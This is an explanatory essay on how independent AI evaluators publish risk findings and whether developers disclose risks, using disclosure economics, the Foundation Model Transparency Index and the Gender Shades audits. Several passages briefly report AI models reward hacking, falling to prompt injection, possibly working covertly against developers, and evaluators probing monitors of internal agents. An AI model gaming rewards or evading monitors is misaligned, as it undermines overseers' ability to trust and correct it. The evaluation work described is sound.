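# Independent evaluators' public risk disclosures and the incentives of AI developers and deployers

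## What do independent evaluators of AI do, and who acts on their findings?

Independent evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) are organisations that test AI systems, or review the companies behind them, and publish at least part of what they find. They are separate from developers, which train AI models and release or use them, and from deployers, which use someone else's model in their own products or decisions. A bank is a deployer when it builds a customer-service assistant on a model it has bought, and public bodies can be deployers too. In most tests, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the evaluator gives the model a series of questions or staged situations and analyses what it does. Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. Some evaluators examine a company's safety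 procedures instead of its model. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking may postpone its release or make it refuse certain requests.

Auditors classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the work of many corporate AI ethics teams in this category. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier or hires someone to do so, usually to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, a body that is at least nominally independent checks the product or company, typically against standards fixed beforehand, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it audits a medical AI tool before the tool reaches the market. A consultant that the company picks and pays can also count as a third party, even if it is not very independent. Facebook,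 for example, engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. By convention, academics, journalists and campaigners who test a system uninvited are not called auditors, though Raji and colleagues credit them with some of the most striking discoveries of bias and harm. The term "independent evaluator" includes anyone separate from the developer and deployer, invited or not.

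### One finding and its readers

On 13 April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, how well a new model from the developer Anthropic could hack. The institute tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

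The institute's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would get through good defences.

On 7 April, according to Insurance Times (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep the model from the general public and give early access to selected technology companies and researchers so that they could patch flaws first. This was its largest decision, and the institute's publication came too late to have caused it. The publication did help to bring in financial regulators. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* links their interest to the institute's result and adds that Anthropic was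 to brief them.

British officials responded within days. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two ministers dated 15 April, cited the test and asked every business leader to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. On 21 April Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote on behalf of the communications regulator Ofcom, telling operators of essential services to assess the risk from the newest models and act on it under their existing duties. The ministers described the model as "substantially" more capable at cyber offence than its predecessors, while Black described it as "incrementally" more capable. Neither letter included the institute's caveat about the missing defenders. In May the financial regulator, the FCA, jointly with the Bank of England and the Treasury,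 told financial firms to find and fix vulnerabilities faster and to consider whether they had appropriate insurance. They did not name the test and said they were setting no new expectations.

Insurers and investors got the finding through intermediaries. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Mythos AI and what it means for insurers* (2026), repeated the institute's figures and warned that a single flaw in widely shared software could hit a large part of an insurer's portfolio at once. It said insurers typically respond to a rise in that kind of risk by leaving customers with more of each loss, demanding stricter security and capping payouts for widespread events. The firm was describing usual practice and did not document any policy rewritten because of this test. In a report of 26 May, summarised by Cybersecurity Dive, credit analysts at S&P Global left open whether Mythos Preview was a turning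 point or another incremental advance. They said the key factor for a borrower's credit was whether the people who govern its use of AI have real authority or only advise. A separate S&P Global article (2026) reported that banks were already tightening their defences, but attributed this to the model itself and not to the institute's evaluation of it.

By then the April numbers were out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also solved a second simulation, which the April version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cyber insurance policies commonly run for twelve months, so test results can go out of date during a policy's term.

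Few ordinary deployers and users could get the model, so they had little part in that case, but they were involved in a more everyday one. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold with OpenAI's technology inside. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that the bear had explained how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex when researchers prompted it. OpenAI, the developer, suspended FoloToy, the deployer, for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, then resumed sales of the bear after a week-long review, as Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* reported. In March 2026 US senators drew on such tests when they urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against companies that market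 these toys as safe, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026).

### Four forms of publication

How readers can use a finding depends a good deal on its form. The longest form is the narrative risk report, which sets out evidence and reasoning and reaches a judgement in words. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review confidential evidence to assess whether agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to do deliberate harm. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the assessment drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' own accounts of how they use agents. METR also reviews what developers write about themselves.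 Its *Updates* includes a review, dated 5 November, of one section of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. Regulators and specialists can use documents like these, but a small business choosing a chatbot probably won't read one.

A test score is much easier to use but covers much less. The security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, performed best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared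 with 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. A deployer that plans to run an openly available model on its own machines can act on these figures directly if it knows which hazard it has to worry about.

A certificate reduces an evaluator's findings to pass or fail. Cyber Essentials, the certificate that the British ministers recommended, covers an organisation's general security rather than an AI system, but it shows how certification works. It offers reassurance, and small organisations that obtain it can also get free cyber insurance. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that holders are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident. Some of that difference may arise because careful firms are more likely to apply.

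Some evaluators rate whole companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says it wants the comparison to put reputational pressure on companies. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute published only averages, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

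### What the buyer does not know

All of these publications are useful because buyers know less than developers, who have seen the training, the internal tests and the incidents. A buyer has seen only a sales page and perhaps a trial version. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that users, insurers, investors and policymakers generally cannot establish from public material the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, or whether somebody softened or withheld bad news. They propose that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify the leading developers' safety and security claims. Several of the authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, which gives them relevant knowledge but also an interest in the proposal.

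The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how such a gap can drive good products out of a market. His example was used cars, and the problem is named after "lemons", American slang for bad ones. Suppose half the vendors of some AI tool sell a sound version, which costs 80 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer, and the other half sell a shoddy version, which costs 20 and is worth 40. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 70. The sound vendors would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only shoddy tools remain and will pay no more than 40, even though each sale of a sound tool would have left buyer and seller 20 better off in total. If a share *s* of the vendors is sound, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60*s*, which covers the sound vendors' costs once *s* reaches two thirds. Below that share, an evaluator whom buyers believe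 can keep sound tools on the market by telling buyers which ones they are.

In Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows what is wrong with the car, but an AI developer may not know what is wrong with its model or its safeguards. An evaluator can therefore discover problems that nobody knew about. In early 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

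### Harm to people outside the sale

Even a fully informed buyer would react to only some of an AI system's risks. When an AI agent deletes its owner's files, the owner bears the loss, so a published failure rate gives buyers a reason to choose something else. The same was true for parents who bought a Kumma bear. External harm, which falls on people who neither sell nor buy the system, gives buyers no such reason. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose developers naturally put the needs of the police first because the police are the users, while the neighbourhood whose safety is at stake may want something quite different.

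The Mythos Preview finding is almost entirely about external harm. The people at risk are the owners of badly defended networks, most of whom will never be Anthropic's customers. Attackers would want the ability that the institute measured, but so would security teams hoping to find their own flaws first, so a high score could make the model more attractive to buyers. Ministers, regulators and banks responded by trying to protect the possible victims, largely at the victims' expense, and insurers that charge more for cyber cover are also charging the possible victims, not the developer. The direct constraint on developers came from government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. Buyers can also bear part of an external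 harm if they might be sued, fined or shamed for what a system does to others.

### Who the evaluators are

A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI independently, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose independence Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The best-known evaluators are small and mostly nonprofit. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC (2026) reported, though donors pledged it about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The nonprofit Transluce tests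 AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

Commercial evaluators include Gray Swan and Vals AI, a start-up that grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. The consulting firm Accenture has also entered the field through its AI business, Faculty. Governments have their own evaluators, such as the AI Security Institute. Academics, journalists and consumer groups also evaluate AI, often with only the access any customer gets, but they can still catch what an official tester misses. Raji and colleagues note that until the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit, the US standards agency NIST regularly tested face-recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups, and so overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than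 white men to be misidentified.

Independent evaluators are a small field, and the developers they deal with have thousands of employees and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Evidence is needed to establish whether evaluators' publications change what developers, deployers and users choose. The Mythos Preview case is a reason not to assume they do, because the developer's main decision came first. Which disclosure rules leave society better off is a separate question, because a rule that serves buyers well may do little for outsiders or may help attackers. Both questions depend on the evaluator's credibility, because readers who cannot repeat a test have to decide whether to believe the result.

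## Why do developers not disclose every risk themselves?

In Akerlof's market, vendors of sound tools leave because they cannot prove their tools' quality to buyers. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if vendors can prove quality, for example by publishing test results that buyers can check, then under certain conditions all but the worst will do so voluntarily, because buyers take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unravelling. If this happened in the AI industry, developers would publish the risks they knew of, and evaluators would only have to look for the ones developers had missed.

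### How silence unravels

In a simple example, four developers each sell one model. Every model is worth 50 to a deployer before accident losses, but the deployer bears those losses, which are expected to be 0, 20, 25 and 30 for the four models. The models are therefore worth 50, 30, 25 and 20. Deployers know these four values but not which model has which. Each developer knows its own model's value and can prove it for free, and deployers pay what they expect a model to be worth.

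Suppose deployers would pay 50, 30, 25 and 20 for four models if they knew each model's risks. If no developer publishes those risks, every model sells for the average, 31.25. The developer of the safest model can get 50 by publishing, so it does. Deployers then know that a silent developer does not have the safest model, and they will pay only 25, the average of the other three. The developer of the model worth 30 therefore publishes too. The remaining two models would sell for 22.50, so the developer of the one worth 25 also publishes. That leaves the riskiest model, for which deployers will pay 20 whether its developer publishes or not.

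In this argument, developers disclose risks without being legally required to. It relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail: publishing is free, deployers know that the developer has the information, they draw the right conclusion from its silence, and they bear the losses themselves.

### What stops it

If publishing costs each developer 10, the developer of the safest model still publishes, since it keeps 40 and would get only 31.25 if every developer stayed silent. The developer of the model worth 30 stays silent, because it would keep only 20 after publishing and gets 25 by staying silent along with the other two. So three models with different risks sell at a common price of 25, and the deployer that buys the riskiest pays 5 too much. The developer of that model also has little reason to improve it. Cutting the expected loss from 30 to 20 would not raise the price, because deployers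 couldn't see the change, and proving it would leave the developer with only 20. At a lower cost, more developers publish, but those with the riskiest models still stay silent. If the cost were 3, for example, only the developers of the two safest models would publish.

The expense of writing a report is probably a small part of why AI developers withhold information about risks. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which scores how much developers publish, lists several reasons developers gave for withholding information. They feared lawsuits over their training data and wanted to protect trade secrets. In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before anything was published. Google has argued that exact figures for the computing power behind a model could help competitors and attackers reconstruct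 its methods. Brundage and colleagues call the general problem the transparency–security trade-off, because the openness that lets outsiders hold a company to account can also help people who want to do harm. Some of these concerns are convenient for the companies that raise them, but they can still be real.

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered buyers who cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to reveal. Suppose again that publishing is free, but that only half of developers have tested their models and the others cannot prove that they haven't. Out of every eight developers, four are untested, with models worth 31.25 on average. Two more know that their models are worth 25 and 20 and keep quiet. Deployers can't tell these six apart, so they pay the group's average of 28.33. By staying silent, the developer that knows it has the riskiest model gets 28.33 for something worth 20.

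Honest ignorance is common enough among AI developers to provide this cover. Some told Bommasani and colleagues that they did not have the information and that producing it would be expensive. Others depended on a cloud provider for energy figures, or on deployers for facts about how people used the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy by giving a developer the point if it states that it lacks a piece of information and names the party that holds it. This works for energy figures but less well for accident risk, because often nobody has the information until someone runs a test, and a duty to publish test results can make developers less willing to test.

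Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious of silence. If deployers assume that a silent developer's model is average and pay 31.25 for it, only the developer of the safest model gains by publishing, even when publishing is free. The other three models sell for 31.25 each but are worth 25 on average. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, observe that people choosing a model commonly rely on its developer's reported results instead of running their own tests. Buyers who compare only those results, without asking which are missing, make the mistake of treating a silent developer's model as average.

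Developers have no reason to disclose risks when outsiders bear all the harm. If four models cause outsiders losses of 0, 20, 25 and 30, each model is still worth 50 to a deployer and sells for 50, so the developer of the safest one gains nothing by disclosing how safe it is. If lawsuits and fines make deployers bear a fifth of the losses, the models are worth 50, 46, 45 and 44 to them. Publishing would then raise the safest developer's price by at most 5, so no developer would publish if doing so cost 10.

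### When buyers cannot see the cost

A developer usually knows much better than its customers what disclosing a risk would cost it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this by giving each seller a disclosure cost that the seller knows and buyers can only guess at. Older models are special cases. If every seller has the same cost, the result is Robert Verrecchia's 1983 fixed-cost model. If each seller's cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, because a seller with nothing to reveal is like one that faces an infinite cost of disclosure.

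When a buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or avoiding a lawsuit, silence hurts the seller less. Some sellers may have a negative cost of disclosure, for instance because they face a penalty for staying quiet, and these will publish bad news. The model was estimated on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that did or did not issue earnings forecasts. Many of the companies that issued forecasts published bad ones, whereas older theories imply that no company publishes news below some threshold. The spread of the estimated disclosure cost was more than twice its average. All of this evidence is from company accounts, and AI developers may face quite different costs.

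One theoretical result that seems especially relevant to AI contradicts the common belief that any cost of disclosure leads to some silence. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, buyers will pay so little for products without disclosures that sellers disclose despite the cost. The four models illustrate this. Suppose the cost stays at 10 but the riskiest model's expected loss rises from 30 to 50, making it worth nothing. The three models other than the safest are then worth 18.33 on average, so the developer of the model worth 30 does better by publishing and keeping 20. The next developer also publishes, keeping 15 rather than the 12.50 it would get by staying silent. Once again, only the riskiest model's developer does not publish. Fear of a disaster can therefore restore unravelling, provided that the deployer would suffer the loss.

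The same costs can also support more than one stable outcome, depending on what buyers expect. If publishing costs 20 in the original example and every other developer is silent, the developer of the safest model gets 31.25 by staying silent and would keep 30 by publishing, so it does not publish. But if deployers expect the safest developer to publish, they will pay a silent one only 25, and publishing becomes worthwhile. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that when several outcomes are stable, markets will settle on the one with the least disclosure, because sellers can persuade buyers to interpret silence more favorably. Their argument is theoretical, and I know of no reason an industry habit of publishing could not last for a while.

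### What AI developers publish

The longest record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team centred on Stanford University has published three times since October 2023. It covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what went into building each developer's flagship model, the model itself and its risks, and how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately and settle any disagreement, and the developer can contest the result before publication. The score measures only disclosure, so a developer can earn points by reporting that its model is dangerous.

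| Edition | Developers scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 12 and 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers | 58 | 33 and 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 developers; the researchers for the other 6 | 41 | 14 and 95 |

The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because both the questions and the list of companies changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 questions from scratch, left nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warned its readers about the comparison for this reason, and in October 2026 still described the third edition as the current one. But some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 and did not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size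 of its training data. Other companies' scores rose, including IBM's, which went from 64 to 95.

In the 2025 results, only 4 of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had evaluated their models' risks before release and reported the results on release, while 12 had published evaluations of what their models could do. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk evaluation. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found a similar imbalance, with developers earning 62% of the available points on capabilities and 24% on risks. Wan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to incentives, since capability results help to sell a model while risk results could bring lawsuits from customers whom the model harms. Outsiders can't tell whether the other nine companies tested for risks and withheld the results or didn't test adequately, which is the uncertainty Dye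 described.

The theory also implies that developers should disclose more to buyers who would bear the losses and know what to ask. In the 2025 index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than double the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But this gap may also reflect who prepared the reports, since all four had prepared their own for the index, compared with two of the seven, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as the rest. With 13 companies, the two explanations are difficult to separate. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, and some said that they share much more with customers than with the public. The disclosure that the theory predicts may thus happen in private, between a developer and a large deployer, while outsiders learn nothing.

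### Did being scored lead to more disclosure?

Developers' scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose between 2023 and 2024, but the rise is better explained by a change of method than by the pressure of being scored publicly. All eight developers scored in both years improved, by 19 points on average, yet the six first scored in 2024 averaged only one point less than those eight. In 2024 the Index's team asked developers to fill in a report, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which added about 14 points to their scores. The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, because three of the six newcomers had released their models openly, compared with three of the other eight, and such developers tend to score higher. The newcomers could also read the 2023 questions before they answered.

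Asking developers directly produced disclosure, at least for a time. It worked again in 2025, when companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 questions each after seeing their first scores, and gained almost 10 points on average. But only 7 of the 23 companies that the team approached in 2025 submitted reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its staff were too busy. All six developers that appear in every edition scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. Wan and colleagues noticed that five of the biggest companies ranked in the middle, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

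### Developers' reports and outsiders' tests

Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers had issued with new models to 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They graded each for detail on seven social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Grades ran from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

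That gap overstates the difference in candour. The researchers found third-party sources by searching for evaluations, so a source without one would rarely enter the sample, whereas a developer's report entered whether or not it covered the subject. The grades also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was. The first problem does not affect the trend within developers' own reports. Their average grade on environmental cost fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025, as most developers stopped reporting information they had shown they could provide.

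The team also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies therefore reported nothing. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help adoption, affect business results or are required by regulation. A third said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it can embarrass them, while bias and unequal performance carry less risk to their reputation. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, but they are what we would expect if developers have little reason to publish harms such as carbon emissions and biased decisions, which fall largely on people who never bought the model.

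### What an outside evaluator can add

Unravelling depends on buyers being able to check what a seller reveals. An evaluator invited by the developer can do that checking, and may also lower the cost of publishing. If the cost in the four-model example fell from 10 to 3, the developer of the model worth 30 would publish as well. The developers of the two riskiest models would still do better by not inviting anyone. An evaluator that needs the developer's consent to run the test or publish the result therefore helps developers that want to disclose, but the others can still stay silent.

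An evaluator can take that choice away from developers only if it can test models without their consent. If one tested all four models and deployers believed the results, the models would sell for 50, 30, 25 and 20, whatever their developers preferred. Cutting the riskiest model's expected loss from 30 to 20 would then earn its developer 10 more, where before it would have earned nothing extra. Gray Swan's public tracker comes close to this arrangement. According to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the firm says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of the findings. It reported that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes in 50.9% of cases, a figure a developer has little reason to volunteer.

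Testing without the developer's consent also has limits. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties concentrate on well-known American models and, after them, Chinese ones, so the developer of an obscure model can still stay silent. Third parties also reported almost nothing about the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms, and only 8% of developers' reports mentioned those conditions. Outsiders also lack information about the energy used in training and about any model that a developer runs internally and has not released.

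## What do developers change when an outsider publishes a finding about them?

An outsider's finding can change what a developer does for several reasons. The developer may not have known about the problem, as when a METR researcher found holes in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The developer may expect to lose sales to a rival that did better. Its executives may hate seeing the problem in the news, and its lawyers may worry that the company can't plead ignorance if a defect it has read about hurts somebody. Its staff may use the finding in arguments with their managers.

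What a developer fixes depends on why it responds. A developer that only lacked information will fix the problem after a private email, so the evaluator need not publish. A developer worried about sales will fix what customers compare, which may leave out harm to people who aren't customers, and one worried about embarrassment will fix whatever the press reported. Staff pressure is hard to observe from outside and does not always work. In June 2018, Amazon employees asked their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling face recognition to the police, a few weeks after the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, published documents about those sales. Amazon kept selling it to them until June 2020, when it announced a pause during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd.

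### Named and unnamed companies

The best-documented AI case concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the products that IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, were selling in May 2017. Some standard test sets of the time were three-quarters male or about 95% lighter-skinned, so a good overall score could hide high error rates for women or darker-skinned people. The study used photographs of parliamentarians from six countries, 45% of them women and 46% darker-skinned, and calculated a separate error rate for each combination of sex and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, while the worst of them misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women.

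In December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies whose products they had tested, and they named the companies publicly the following February. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table gives each product's error gap, the difference in percentage points between its error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

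| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions by the second test. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, so they did not narrow the gap by doing worse on other people. They could not have trained on the test photographs, because the researchers had not released them, but the paper gave enough detail to build a similar set.

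The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less informative. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so the study compares the named companies' improvement with only the 2018 error rates of the others. In August 2018, Kairos (6.6%) and Amazon (8.7%) already had lower overall error rates than Face++ (9.9%) and IBM (12.1%) had a year earlier, so the unnamed companies may have been improving as well. Kairos also knew about the original study, and its founder had responded to it publicly. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and the three named companies are unlikely to have made such large improvements for the same neglected group in the same months by chance. The audit probably caused much of the improvement, but its exact share is unknown.

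It is harder to tell which reason led the companies to act. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, in time for the researchers to mention it when they presented the study at a conference. IBM must have started work before the press coverage, but it also knew the study would be published. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days, releasing theirs more than four months after The New York Times reported the study.

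IBM also published its own error rate for the new version on darker-skinned women, 3.46%, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer. Anyone who relied on IBM's announcement would have thought the problem nearly solved, which is a good reason for evaluators to retest.

Later effects were mixed. IBM built a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM has since stopped producing face-recognition software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023. Buolamwini founded the league, so this is the auditors' own account of their influence. The 2020 protests also came between the audit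 and these decisions, so the audit was at most part of the cause.

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed work by journalists, regulators, law firms and campaigners. They concluded that results such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule were "fairly uncommon". *Gender Shades* had advantages that many audits lack. It named several competitors at once, so each company could see that its rivals had the same reason to act, and the researchers could test the products with the same access as any paying customer.

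### Tasks that nobody had audited

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked at what audited companies had done on other tasks. In October 2019 they tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. Earlier audits had covered Microsoft and Amazon only on gender, and no published audit had covered Clarifai. This table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst groups on each task.

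| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Guessing age to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft's and Amazon's accuracy gaps on gender classification had almost vanished. Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points amounts to one wrong answer among 400 pictures of darker-skinned women, with 20 pictures of each celebrity. But both companies had gaps of about 29 points on age classification. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks they have been publicly tested on.

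Their figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so we don't know whether the companies neglected them or tried to narrow them and failed. Age is also harder to guess than gender, and even Microsoft, the best of the three, was right only 74% of the time. Clarifai, which had never been audited, had a much smaller age gap than the audited companies, partly because it did badly on almost everyone. The figures do show that a good result on gender is no evidence of a good result on anything else, and a police force or employer that had read only about the gender fix could easily assume otherwise.

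Another objection concerned the audited task itself. Software that guesses gender can harm transgender people even when its guess matches the label in the dataset, so a company could spend a lot on improving the score of a product that some of the people affected would rather see withdrawn. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can make such a product seem normal.

### Effort follows the score

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general account of this problem. They analysed an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage.

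Publishing a finding can reduce harm even if it distorts a developer's priorities, provided it brings in enough new effort. Suppose a developer's safety team has 12 weeks to divide between two hazards. On each hazard, the first week of work averts 19 units of harm, and each later week averts 2 fewer than the one before. Six weeks on each hazard avert 168 units in total. An evaluator then publishes a score for one hazard, and the team moves two weeks to it from the other. The score improves, but the total falls to 160. If the team spends all 12 weeks on the scored hazard, the total falls to 96. But if the developer is embarrassed by the score and adds two weeks of work, the team might spend nine weeks on the scored hazard and five on the other. The total is then 174, more than before publication. The named face-analysis companies did seem to make an extra effort on gender, since hardly any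 group's results got worse.

The best-known evidence that published scores can backfire comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for hospitals and surgeons that performed coronary bypass operations. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and three other economists compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. Surgeons could improve their published rates by operating better or by choosing healthier patients, because the states' adjustment for illness missed signs of risk that doctors could see. After publication, surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. One benefit was that very sick patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, but the economists concluded that publishing the rates left patients worse off overall, at least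 in the short run.

AI developers can choose which version of a model to submit for evaluation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers from two unnamed models. The operator let some large companies test many private versions and publish only the result they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best one is real, but only if the company releases that version. The Llama 4 version that Meta had ranked was not the one the public could download.

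Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes in the same ranking, and Chatbot Arena's operator disputed parts of their analysis. Chatbot Arena also measures people's preferences rather than safety. But a developer could use the same tactic with any risk score if it can take the test repeatedly and choose which result to publish.

One remedy is to keep the test secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of them. The developer wants the highest published score and may know about tasks, including hazards, that the evaluator does not. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. The researchers prove that as long as the list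 is incomplete, no fixed test can guarantee the best result for society.

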